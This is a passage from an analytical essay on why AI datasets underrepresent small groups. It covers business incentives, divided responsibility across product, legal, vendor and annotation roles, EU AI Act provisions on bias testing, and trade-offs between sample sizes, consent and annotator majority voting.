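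| | Failures in the small group | Failures among everyone else | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,000 | 19,800 | 21,800 |
| After photographing the small group | 500 | 19,800 | 20,300 |
| After improving the system for everyone else | 2,000 | 14,850 | 16,850 |

Improving the system for everyone else prevents 4,950 failures, while photographing the small group prevents 1,500. If every customer is worth the same to the company, it earns more by improving the system for everyone else. The gap between the groups then grows from 18 percentage points to 18.5, even though the system has improved on average. Managers can make this choice without being prejudiced or ignorant, and a perfect datasheet would inform them without changing which option earns more.

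Advocates can reply that the company should include the cost of a scandal or a lawsuit. That could reverse the decision, but the small group would then depend on attracting journalists or lawyers. People who aren't customers count for even less, as when a person's face ends up in a police database and they have no choice in which system the police buy.

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. They found that business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Zhao and colleagues heard the same thing from the curator who fought with clients over the last 1% of users.

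Others object that the business argument gives companies a reason to look fair, which is often cheaper than being fair. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) warns that companies can game fairness measures as a form of "ethics-washing", the use of ethics to improve their image. The hypothetical bank with a gap of 20 points on one metric and zero on another could do this without lying if it published only the second result.

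Cunningham and colleagues discuss a data version of this, called "diversity-washing". A company adds speech from an under-represented community to its dataset and advertises the improvement, but doesn't ask the community for consent or give it any say in how the recordings are used. This makes the dataset's composition fairer without making the process behind it any fairer. Many respondents in the study were sceptical of diversity efforts that amount to a checklist.

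Practitioners suspect this and scholars warn about it, but it's hard to tell how common it is because neither of these papers compares companies' public claims with their datasets. Concern for reputation can also do some good, since a company that has advertised its fair data gives journalists and employees a standard to hold it to.

I think the business argument is worth making to a manager who would otherwise do nothing, but it can't be the main reason to collect data on small groups, because it is weakest where data is most lacking.

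### Team cuts and political opposition

The business argument also depends on what customers and governments want, which can change quickly. Platformer reported that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept other responsible AI staff. Later that year, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to generative AI. Companies can have good reasons to spread such specialists among product teams, where they may hear about a dataset earlier, but they then also have a manager whose main goal is to release the product.

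In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't stop a company from testing whether a face recognition system works equally well for older women. But employees who used to win support by saying that important customers wanted fairness now have to consider that the federal government, a very large customer, may dislike the word, and some may call the same work accuracy testing instead.

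The order's effect on datasets is much less clear. Yan and colleagues did their interviews in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues finished collecting data in March 2024, so neither study can show what the order changed. Showing an effect would require comparing the same teams' budgets or datasets before and after the order, and companies rarely publish either.

### The companies' side

Companies can reasonably answer some of this criticism, because many projects have little to do with fairness. A model that predicts when a pump will fail may need no demographic data. According to *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications*, many projects without customers or demographic information may need no human review for bias. Requiring a full fairness audit of every dataset would waste time that staff could spend on a hiring system.

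Small teams also have less choice about how to spend their time. Most of the participants in *Practitioner Insights* worked in teams of four to 12 people, often for clients who set the requirements and the deadline. If a client has paid for a working product by March, the developers can't decide on their own to spend April recruiting more volunteers. One participant would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. This leaves the problems unsolved but gives the person who controls the money a chance to pay for fixing them.

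De Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, interviewed 22 software professionals, mostly about problems they had found and fixed. One recalled that when a problem kept recurring, the team went back to the research literature to look for other models. The client, who had paid for software, didn't understand why and asked, "Okay, but what about the software?" To an outsider, time spent reading papers about bias looks much like a delay.

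The researchers use the term "fairness debt" for decisions that save effort now and make later corrections expensive. For the face dataset, asking for consent at the start might add a few weeks, while asking thousands of people after release may be impossible. Developers could use the comparison with debt to explain to a client why early work on data saves money.

But the comparison with technical debt is flawed. Shortcuts in ordinary software usually slow the company's own development later and lead to more repairs, whereas much of the harm from shortcuts on fairness falls on the people the system fails. The company may never face the consequences itself, so it has less reason to avoid these shortcuts.

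Some teams don't accept these limits. Four participants in *Practitioner Insights* treated fairness as a core value, and some of them said they would extend a deadline to work on it. Their projects were ordinary AI projects in areas including health care and marketing, so deadlines don't always rule out fairness work. But a developer can extend a deadline only if the client or manager agrees.

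## The view that no one role controls the dataset

A team with plenty of time and a sympathetic manager can still fail to build the dataset it wants, because nobody on the team decides everything about it. Most fairness guidance is written for a single "dataset creator" who can choose whom to record, what to ask them and how to label the result. In a company, a product manager sets the budget, an engineer tests the model, a lawyer approves the collection, a vendor finds people to record and annotators label the recordings. These people have different duties, mean different things by "fair" and "quality", and see different parts of the data. On this view, much guidance goes unused because nobody has the power or the information to follow all of it.

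### A request for more speakers

In a hypothetical example, a user researcher at a dictation software company notices that the software gets 24% of words wrong for speakers of a minority dialect and 8% wrong for everyone else. The researcher asks for recordings of 200 dialect speakers, and nobody refuses.

| Person | Decision | What is left of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Pays for half, because few customers speak the dialect | 100 speakers |
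| Engineer | Adds the recordings to the training data, but still judges the software by its overall error rate | 100 speakers and no separate test |
| Lawyer | Approves the recordings, but not a label showing who speaks the dialect | 100 speakers whom nobody can pick out later |
| Vendor | Recruits 100 people who live in the right region | About 60 dialect speakers |
| Annotators | Follow an instruction to write standard English | About 60 dialect speakers, some with wrong transcripts |

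Each decision probably looked reasonable to the person who made it. But the company now has less than a third of the speakers the researcher asked for, and it can't tell whether the software has improved for them.

### Choosing what to measure and for whom

Madaio and colleagues studied the first two steps by asking product teams to plan an evaluation comparing a system's performance between groups. They interviewed a manager on each of ten teams, then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops. The teams decided what good performance meant, which groups the system might perform worse for and what data they would need. The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning in the weeks between workshops, but none did.

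Some teams already had a standard metric, such as the word error rate in speech recognition, which is roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. But an engineer who applies a standard metric to all speakers together can miss a gap between groups. If dialect speakers are 1% of the dictation company's customers, its overall error rate is 8.16%. Closing the entire gap would reduce that to 8%, a change the engineer might not notice.

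Other teams disagreed about the metric itself. On a team building a fraud detector, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business staff wanted one that flagged fewer clients. A team member said the disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight". The two sides eventually met and compromised, but they discussed only overall performance, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag took no part. Better communication between roles can therefore settle a dispute among colleagues without making the system fairer to the people it affects.

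The teams also listed far more groups than they could evaluate, and they argued about which to put first. One text prediction team had dealt with British English early because it was easy to fix, although British speakers are hardly a marginalised group. A member of that team guessed that failures with African American English would do more harm. This person wanted the company to give every team a list of groups to consider, but conceded that the right groups depend on the product. A central list could stop a team from forgetting dialects, but someone would still have to decide which dialects matter for a product such as dictation.

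### Getting permission to collect the data

Several of these teams said their companies' privacy rules kept them from collecting the demographic data they needed. One participant didn't think the company had any approved way to collect it. Some teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their own data but realized this would mostly give them English text from "people who type like us". The dictation company would have the same problem if it recorded its own staff.

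A lawyer and a researcher can also misunderstand each other. The researcher wants a dialect label to test the software, while the lawyer may see it as a record of ethnicity, because dialect often correlates with ethnicity. They might agree on a label that speakers consent to and that the company uses only for testing, but someone has to know enough about both law and evaluation to suggest it.

Even when a team gets its data, it may discover a legal problem late. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations whose jobs included responsible AI. One of them, a program manager, often saw teams try to correct unfairness by collecting demographic data, without realising that this created a privacy problem.

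Lawyers have had little chance to reply. Two of Varanasi and Goyal's participants had a background in law, but the workshop teams sent only managers, designers and technical staff. Most of what these researchers know about legal obstacles therefore comes from people who wanted permission. A lawyer might say that teams ask too late, or can't explain why they need the data.

### What vendors and annotators can't tell the team

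Kapania, Taylor and Wang, in *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 44 about diversity among annotators. The practitioners had thoughtful ideas about diversity but rarely planned annotation with it in mind, partly because they couldn't see how annotators were hired. Such a team can ask a vendor for dialect speakers but can't check whether it gets them. Similarly, the curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues couldn't find out what their vendors paid.

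Practitioners' ideas about quality are another obstacle. *A hunt for the Snark* also reports that practitioners confused diversity with bias and saw it as "a source of variability to be corrected" (quoted in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, 2024). Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from seven conferences, criticise the same habit of treating disagreement between people as noise. A vendor has little reason to recruit people who will disagree if its customers want consistent labels.

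Annotators often have little say over the labels either. For a 2020 study, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that annotate images. They found that the interests of clients and managers shaped the work far more than annotators' personal views, which earlier researchers had mostly blamed for biased labels. Annotators had to apply categories that others had chosen, even arbitrary ones. Two companies can't represent a whole industry, but the researchers watched the work themselves instead of relying only on clients' accounts.

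Transcribing speech can go wrong in the same way. In African American English, "he be working" means he usually works. An annotator told to write standard English might type "he is working", which means he is working now. An annotator who speaks the dialect would know that this was wrong, but might have no way to tell the engineer. If the annotator typed the words as spoken, the vendor might count them as a mistake. The engineer would receive tidy transcripts and have no reason to suspect a problem.

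Some organisations give the people who label data more control. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes eight months of fieldwork with Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets for detecting online abuse. In weekly online sessions, eight to ten people from feminist media organisations added slurs to a shared list and recorded how severe each one was and why it was harmful. For another dataset, 23 contributors helped write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models, and together they chose one of the dataset's two subjects.

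This arrangement removes much of the distance between the person who designs the categories and the person who applies them. But Tattle still had to work out what to pay contributors, what rights they had over their contributions and whose views should decide disputes. The lead researcher also helped run the Hindi project, so the account is well informed but not independent. Many vendors' customers would find this arrangement hard to copy, because Tattle works with small groups of people who already know the subject well.

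Vendors may also hide where data comes from. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own networks. Four, all of whom worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security, raised concerns about vendors misrepresenting consent. Participants said that vendors claim to be the original source of data they got elsewhere, and that a buyer can't tell whether a vendor has mixed data from people who consented with data from people who didn't. The four may know more about such risks than their colleagues, or their jobs may make them more suspicious.

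Four people's concerns aren't enough to establish how common the practice is. But ten of the 15 participants said they had to trust more or less blindly that outside companies complied, and participants thought even visiting a supplier wouldn't confirm it. The dictation company's lawyer could ask for and receive written confirmation that every speaker had consented when some had not.

### What later developers can't see

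The problem gets worse when one company builds on another's work. Suppose the dictation company sells access to its speech model, and a second company uses it in note-taking software for clinics. A doctor notices that the notes contain more mistakes when patients speak the dialect. The doctor can complain to the second company, but that company has never seen the recordings. The dictation company has the recordings but can't tell which speakers use the dialect, and only the vendor knows how it recruited the speakers.

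Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe such arrangements as algorithmic supply chains. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. They make an argument about how these chains work and don't measure how often data problems get lost in them, but their argument explains why a good datasheet may not help. If the dictation company writes one and the second company never passes it on, the clinic learns nothing from it.

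Participants in the study by McCormack and colleagues disagreed about who is responsible in such cases. Some were certain that the company providing the AI system was responsible, wherever the data came from. Others thought responsibility became unclear when several companies had built parts of the system, or when a company had bought data that later caused problems. Technical staff tended to talk about weaknesses in the system, while people in marketing and business development thought outside providers or the compliance department should handle the matter.

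The European Union's AI Act gives the main responsibility to the provider that puts the system on the market. The provider therefore has a reason to question vendors closely, but the Act doesn't ensure that it gets answers. Even inside a single company, 11 of the 15 participants reported trouble keeping documentation up to date. Some people phoned colleagues to ask what a field in the data meant or looked for the staff who had collected it, which a developer at another company usually can't do.

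### The people who translate between roles

Some employees try to close these gaps themselves. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had all worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. They interviewed 17 of the practitioners, then held five workshops in which six of the interviewees and six new participants discussed how their teams worked together and how they would like to work together.

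Participants said engineers and data scientists tended to judge a model by its output, without thinking about how customers used it. Designers and product managers knew more about customers but often couldn't turn that knowledge into a test. One product manager therefore used regular team meetings to go through the model's errors with engineers and product staff. A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. At the dictation company, the researcher could use a meeting like this to explain what a 24% error rate does to a message, and the engineer could explain why a separate test needs a dialect label.

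Fairness work takes a lot of time, and employers rarely notice it. Most participants' employers didn't count it in annual reviews. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions about fairness, so she wrote a short course in her spare time. The company later gave it to all new employees, and keeping it current sometimes took several major revisions in a week. The engineer, a woman of colour, was often uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness should come first.

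Translating a concern into numbers can also lose part of its meaning. One product manager gave models a score from 1 to 10, partly because engineers dislike low scores. Others used percentages to get data scientists' attention, although they knew the numbers left out much of the harm. If the researcher at the dictation company reduced the complaint to a single error rate, the engineer might take it seriously but never learn that some mistakes reverse the meaning of a sentence.

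Varanasi and Goyal found that colleagues often disagreed about what a value meant before they tried to build anything. For example, people who all supported equity chose different features, such as skin tone, to represent it. At one non-profit, about half of a data scientist's colleagues wanted the same principles for every product, and the other half were strongly opposed. Such disputes often led teams to drop the discussion.

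Practitioners had found ways to make these discussions easier. One organiser added controversial objections to a team's exercises, worded as if the team had raised them, so that members argued with each other instead of resenting an outsider. An engineer working on health care in India took colleagues to meet the people who would use the system. Varanasi and Goyal relied on practitioners' accounts of these methods and didn't test whether the resulting systems were fairer.

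The timing of a discussion also matters. Another engineer said that fairness complaints could mean rebuilding a model from scratch, because the problem usually started in the data. If a team meets after the vendor has delivered the recordings, even a good discussion may only lead it to conclude that it needs to record people again.

### Whether weak incentives explain poor coordination

People who blame incentives can accept everything so far and still reject the explanation, because they think colleagues coordinate well when their employer makes them. If the dictation company promoted people for reducing the gap between dialects, the engineer would ask for a separate test, and the product manager would insist on checking the vendor's recruits.

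The best evidence for this comes from a data scientist who spoke to Deng and colleagues. The company had repeatedly refused to adopt the data scientist's fairness checklists. It already required every product team to complete a privacy assessment before a launch, so a teammate suggested adding some fairness questions to that form. The roles and the people stayed the same, but teams now had to answer the questions, and people from elsewhere in the company began asking how they could work on fairness.

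However, answering questions on a form is a fairly weak test of coordination, and the data scientist didn't think the arrangement would last without more support from senior managers. The participants who used this tactic all worked for companies with at least 25,000 employees. Companies that large are more likely to have an established privacy process to build on.

Incentives also explain less about what happens outside the company. Giving the product manager a bonus doesn't tell her how the vendor hired its annotators, and an annotator in another country may never learn that the manager cares about dialect. The company could offer the vendor more money for verified dialect speakers, but would still need a way to verify them. Rewards can even make people less honest. McCormack and colleagues report that, according to some participants, bonuses often depended on obtaining compliance certificates,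 which encouraged staff to do the minimum or even lie to get them.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by comparing similar teams that make similar requests. Some teams would get time and credit for fairness work, and others would get a shared process, such as joint meetings, common definitions and direct contact with annotators.

| What the teams receive | If poor coordination is a symptom of weak incentives | If divided control is a separate problem |
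|---|---|---|
| Time and credit only | Most requests survive intact, because people work out how to cooperate | Managers approve more requests, but vendors and annotators still misunderstand them |
| A shared process only | Little changes, because people skip the meetings | Managers approve no more requests, but misunderstandings become rarer |

Nobody appears to have run this comparison, and experiments are rare in the field. Of the 161 studies reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Madaio and colleagues call for research on organisations that require staff to compare performance between groups, since their own participants did so voluntarily. Such research would be a good start, because it would show which difficulties remain when staff are required to do this work.

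A cheaper method would be to follow real requests and record where each one falls short. When a manager refuses to pay for 100 of the 200 speakers, the cause is probably the company's priorities. When a vendor recruits people from the right region who don't speak the dialect, everyone may have wanted the request to succeed. The interviews contain examples of both kinds of loss, so incentives probably don't explain the whole problem, but nobody has measured which kind of loss is greater.

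### Whether to name one responsible owner

If control is too divided, a company could put one person in charge. Hutchinson and colleagues want a named owner for the documents in each phase, and two of the participants in Ireland and the UK wanted companies to be required to have an AI oversight role, similar to the data protection officer that European privacy law requires. At the dictation company, an owner could follow the request from start to finish, ask the vendor how it had checked the speakers' dialect, and notice that the annotators' instructions would defeat the purpose of the recordings.

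But colleagues may treat the owner's appointment as permission to stop thinking about fairness. Varanasi and Goyal describe practitioners who became responsible for their team's values because nobody else would. Colleagues regarded one of them, a technical manager in charge of data collection, as "the face of privacy". These practitioners had to teach everyone else while doing their normal jobs, and two gave up the extra work.

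Varanasi and Goyal contrast them with the formal "ethics owners" in earlier research by Metcalf and colleagues. The ethics owners' employers had defined their tasks and gave them credit for the work. This suggests that an official title can help, but only if the company also reduces the person's other work and counts fairness in their appraisal.

A formal position doesn't guarantee that colleagues will cooperate. The manager of a central responsible AI programme at a large company told Varanasi and Goyal that some teams arrived with a list of possible harms, some came only because they had been told to, and others were looking for help without knowing that the programme existed. A central expert also knows less about each product than the people who build it. Some companies have formed committees with members from several departments, which spreads the knowledge but may leave nobody clearly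 responsible.

An owner therefore needs power as well as a title. At the dictation company, that would mean a budget to replace the 40 speakers who don't know the dialect, a contract that lets the owner question the vendor and talk to annotators, and the authority to delay a release. Without these powers, the owner may be the only person who knows everything that went wrong with the request and still be unable to fix it. The product manager, engineer and lawyer would also have to keep their own duties.

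## The view that the demands of fairness conflict

Suppose the dictation company gives one person the budget, the vendor contract and the authority to delay a release. That person could follow any single piece of fairness guidance but might not be able to follow all of it. Recording each speaker's ethnicity would let the company test its software on every group, but it would create a list that some speakers did not want. On this view, a company could fix its tools, its incentives and its division of labour and still have to choose between such demands.

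Some demands of fairness seem to conflict only because the curator lacks the money to meet them all, and the curator can ask a funder for more. Other demands would conflict even with an unlimited budget, so someone has to decide which should take priority.

### Equal or proportional numbers

A test set can include people in proportion to their share of a system's users, which reflects how the system is used. It can instead include the same number from each group, which makes small groups easier to measure.

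Suppose a team builds a test set of 10,000 records for a face recognition system, and one group makes up 2% of the users. A proportional set has 200 records from that group. If the system gets 10% of them wrong, the team knows the group's true error rate to within about 4.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of records. With 5,000 records from the group, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points.

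If the error rate for everyone else is 7%, the two designs compare as follows.

| | Proportional (200 and 9,800) | Equal (5,000 and 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for the small group | 10%, give or take 4.2 points | 10%, give or take 0.8 |
| Error rate for everyone else | 7%, give or take 0.5 | 7%, give or take 0.7 |
| Gap between them | 3 points, give or take 4.2 | 3 points, give or take 1.1 |
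| Average error rate in the test set | 7.1% | 8.5% |

With the proportional set, the team can't tell whether the system treats the group worse, because a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. With the equal set, the gap is clear, and the team still measures everyone else almost as well. But the equal set's average error rate of 8.5% overstates the 7.1% that users as a whole will experience.

The team can correct the average by weighting each group by its real share. Adding 98% of 7% to 2% of 10% gives 7.1% again. The equal set can therefore serve both purposes, as long as someone recorded which group each person belongs to. The equal set is more expensive, because a team recruiting at random would have to approach about 250,000 people to find 5,000 from the smaller group. For test data, then, the problem is mostly a shortage of people from that group.

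However much money a company has, it must still decide which population its test set should represent proportionally. If dialect speakers stopped using its dictation software because it kept getting their words wrong, they are now a small share of its users, and a test set that matches current users will include very few of them. The company could instead match the population of the country, or of every country where it hopes to sell. Each choice gives some people more weight than others, and no calculation can determine which is fair.

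### Every combination or an affordable number

A team can collect equal amounts of data from two groups, but probably not from hundreds. Suppose it wants its face dataset to cover every combination of 6 skin tones, 3 genders, 5 age bands and 10 regions. There are 900 combinations, so the team would need 45,000 images to have 50 of each, and it would still learn little about any one combination.

| Images per combination | Total images | Margin for one combination with a 10% error rate |
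|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45,000 | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 180,000 | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 | 4.5 million | 0.8 points |

Andrews and colleagues cite a cost of $1.08 per image for crowdsourced pictures of objects. At that price, the smallest of these sets would cost about $49,000 and the largest about $4.9 million. Pictures of people who have given informed consent would cost more. Some combinations may also be so rare in a region that collectors could not find 5,000 people on any budget.

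A team that compares 900 small groups will also flag gaps that don't exist. If the system works equally well for everyone and the team tests each group at the 95% level, it should expect about 45 false alarms. Ferrara (2026) reports in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard audits often flag small groups because of noise, and miss real gaps in large ones because they apply the same fixed threshold to everyone. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. An auditor can then report that there is too little data to judge a group, which is more honest than calling the system fair or unfair.

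Researchers run into the same difficulty. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods for reducing unfairness on 44 datasets. For datasets with fewer than four sensitive attributes, they tested each attribute and each pair. For those with four or more, they left out the pairs to keep the number of tests manageable, so they examined how identities combine least in the datasets with the most information about them.

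For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations about the use of demographic data. The researchers point out that five attributes with four options each make 1,024 groups. Some practitioners used written feedback from clients and users to find the groups their systems failed. Others didn't know where to stop adding categories, and one product manager said that almost nobody feels they have the authority to say which groups matter. A participant in healthcare worried that a patient who gives a rare answer becomes a group of one, from which nothing can be learned, when a broader category might have helped.

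The team with the face dataset can avoid much of the expense because each image counts towards several comparisons. A balanced set of 45,000 images has 7,500 for each skin tone. It has 1,500 for each pairing of skin tone and age band, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

If the team only needs each pair of characteristics to appear, it can collect as few as 60 of the 900 combinations. It needs one for each of the 60 pairings of skin tone and region, and it can spread the genders and age bands across these so that every other pair appears too. At 50 images per combination, this takes 3,000 images instead of 45,000.

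The smaller set would be enough to reveal a severe failure on darker-skinned women, like the one in the commercial gender classifiers, but it could miss a failure confined to darker-skinned women over 70 in one region. The team can add combinations it has reason to worry about, but someone has to tell the team about them, and the people affected may have no way to do so.

### Measuring groups or leaving people unclassified

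All these calculations assume that the team knows each person's group. Companies often don't, and not always because they are indifferent.

Almost every practitioner who spoke to Andrus and colleagues described missing demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had information on gender and age. Few practitioners outside hiring, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, although they thought it mattered in every field. A product manager at a social media company said that people ask "Where's race?" every time the team does an assessment.

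Part of the reason is European data protection law, which gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Most of the participants worked in the United States, but their companies' lawyers tended to follow the European approach. The law also encourages companies to collect no more data than they need. A team checking whether a product is unfair has trouble showing that it needs the data, because it can't yet show that there is a problem.

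Lawyers also fear that if a company's test finds discrimination and the company has no plan to fix it, the result could become evidence in a lawsuit. American lenders have to collect demographic data for mortgages but are almost entirely barred from doing so for other credit, so some estimate people's race from their surnames and addresses. Compliance staff use the estimates to test a finished model and send it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see the data, which protects customers' privacy and stops engineers from gaming the test, but also makes it harder for them to learn what went wrong.

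Users may also not want to share personal information. One social media team asked people whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse. The consensus was no, because people suspected the company would use the information to decide what not to show them. The researchers recruited some interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of obstacles companies face than of how common each one is.

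The categories used to collect the data can also misdescribe people. The product manager at the social media company was careful when reporting results by gender, because a user who chooses "custom gender" is not necessarily non-binary, and "unknown" covers both people who declined to answer and people who saw no reason to answer. The errors are more personal when software or a stranger assigns the label. *Facing Identity* (2024), a paper on AI that analyses faces, discusses earlier studies in which automatic gender labels conflicted with people's own identities.

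These labels come from product teams as well as annotators. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, interviewed technology workers who build computer vision products and found that they drew on their own backgrounds and experience to decide what an identity category would mean. When a team lacked experience relevant to a category, the product could cause harm that nobody on the team had foreseen. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, describe a similar influence among workers hired to collect and label images, even though clients expect them to be quick and objective.

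Andrews and colleagues recommend asking people to describe themselves. This is more respectful than guessing, but it sometimes measures the wrong thing. A consultant who spoke to Andrus and colleagues had worked on a system whose users might treat each other differently based on perceived race. To study this, the company would need to know how strangers classify each person's race, so someone would have to guess it.

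Researchers at Sony AI have tried to do without categories. *New Dataset Labeling Breakthrough Strips Social Constructs in Image Recognition* describes a dataset of 638,180 judgements on 4,921 faces, in which annotators looked at three faces at a time and picked the one least like the other two. A model can learn from these judgements which faces people find similar without anyone naming a race. But the judgements alone can't show that a system fails Black women, because they don't record which faces belong to Black women. Avoiding labels for the people pictured also meant collecting personal information about the annotators, whose age, gender identity and nationality are included in the dataset.

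Alice Xiang, who leads Sony's work on AI ethics and co-authored the study by Andrus and colleagues, argues that privacy protects people only from being seen. Sony AI's *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'* summarises her proposal for a right not to be disproportionately "mis-seen" by AI. Someone who appears in no dataset has kept their privacy, but a face recognition system may still mistake them for a criminal suspect. More data on people like them would make that error less likely.

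### What European law allows

The European Union has settled part of this conflict by law. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other systems and relaxing the requirement that the use be strictly necessary. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that European data protection authorities raised concerns about the proposal in January 2026. According to its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement restored the strict necessity requirement.

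The result is Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4a covers organisations that provide or use any AI system or model, high-risk or not. Outside the duties of high-risk providers, it applies only to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination.

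A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet several conditions:

- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and records who has access.
- It doesn't let any other party receive or access the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
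- It documents why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The extension to other systems allows companies to look for bias but doesn't require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look, but the same amendment postponed that duty until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For now, a company can choose not to test, and it still has a reason not to if its lawyers fear what a test might find.

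The new rule helps a company that wants to test its own hiring tool, because it provides a legal basis for the test. It helps curators much less, because a team that publishes a face dataset with people's ethnicity gives other parties access to that data. The team would need a different legal basis, such as explicit consent from everyone in the pictures. A company that deletes its data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again next year to check that the bias hasn't returned.

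The ban on outside access is also hard to reconcile with a suggestion Andrus and colleagues discuss, that a trusted outside body hold the sensitive data and run the tests. People might be more willing to disclose their ethnicity to such a body than to a technology company, but a company that collected the data under Article 4a couldn't pass it on.

### Scale or consent

One curator told Zhao and colleagues that nobody can ask permission from everyone in a billion pictures. Checking the pictures is nearly as impractical. Spending ten seconds on each of the 400 million images in LAION-400M would take about 1.1 million hours, or roughly 550 years of full-time work for one person.

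The Indian organisation Tattle works at the opposite extreme. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that its 23 contributors wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts in six 90-minute workshops. If everyone attended every workshop, each prompt took about six minutes of contributors' time, including discussion. At that rate, a million prompts would take about 100,000 hours.

A team can oversee some aspects of a huge dataset by checking a sample. A random sample of 10,000 pictures is enough to estimate the share that show a child to within about one percentage point, whether the dataset has a million pictures or a billion. But a sample that size is unlikely to catch rare dangers. If one picture in a million showed abuse, LAION-400M would contain about 400 such pictures, and the sample would have only a 1% chance of including any.

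The conflict between scale and consent is one of the hardest to resolve. A curator needs permission from every person in a dataset, because permission from 10,000 people doesn't cover anyone else. Even an unlimited budget wouldn't help much, since some people would refuse at any price and the curator could never locate others.

Asking for consent can also make a dataset less representative. Suppose a team invites 9,800 people from a majority and 200 from a small group that has reason to distrust researchers. If 60% of the majority agree but only 20% of the small group do, the dataset will have 5,880 people from the majority and 40 from the small group. The small group's share falls from 2% of those invited to 0.7% of the dataset. The team could restore it by inviting 600 people from the small group, but it would then be asking three times as many people from the group that is less willing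 to take part.

One answer is to test a system on a small dataset whose participants all consented to the use of their pictures, such as the benchmark described in ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* (2025), and train it on a larger one. The test can then expose failures using only these pictures. However, the people in the training data still haven't consented, so this answer protects only the few thousand people in the test set.

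Others reply that a company doesn't have to train on a billion pictures and could build a smaller or less capable system, or none at all. Developers will object that a weaker system makes more mistakes, possibly on the same people whose privacy the company wants to respect. But the extra pictures would prevent those mistakes only if they included enough of those people, and curators who looked for web images from Africa and the Middle East found few.

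### Consistent labels or diverse ones

A majority vote among annotators removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove the judgement of the people who understand the item best.

Suppose one in five annotators belongs to a community that finds a phrase insulting. All of them would mark the phrase as offensive, and nobody else would. If a curator picks five annotators at random and uses the majority label, the phrase will be labelled offensive only about 6% of the time. With 15 annotators, the chance falls to about 0.4%. So hiring more annotators, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, makes the community's judgement even less likely to determine the label.

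The curator can avoid this by keeping every label. Tattle goes further and treats contributors' subjective views as something to record in the dataset. But anyone who builds a content filter from such data still has to decide whether to remove the phrase. Keeping the labels therefore postpones the decision, which helps only if the person who makes it looks at the disagreement rather than letting software take the majority label again.

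Some disagreement among annotators comes from carelessness. A curator can try to separate it from differences in perspective by checking whether annotators from the same community agree with each other. But this requires knowing the annotators' backgrounds, which they may have good reasons to keep private.

Filters raise the same difficulty before annotation begins. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured what the list of obscene words had removed from C4, the large collection of web text. They used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so the percentages may be inexact for web pages, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

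The list did catch what its users wanted to remove. Groups of pages that were mostly sexual accounted for about 31% of the removed text that the researchers analysed. In small samples of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were offensive or sexual, but 22% and 36% respectively were not. Without the filter, the dataset would therefore have included a lot of pornography, but the filter also removed ordinary writing by and about minorities. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues still describe the list as one of the most widely used for filtering toxic language.

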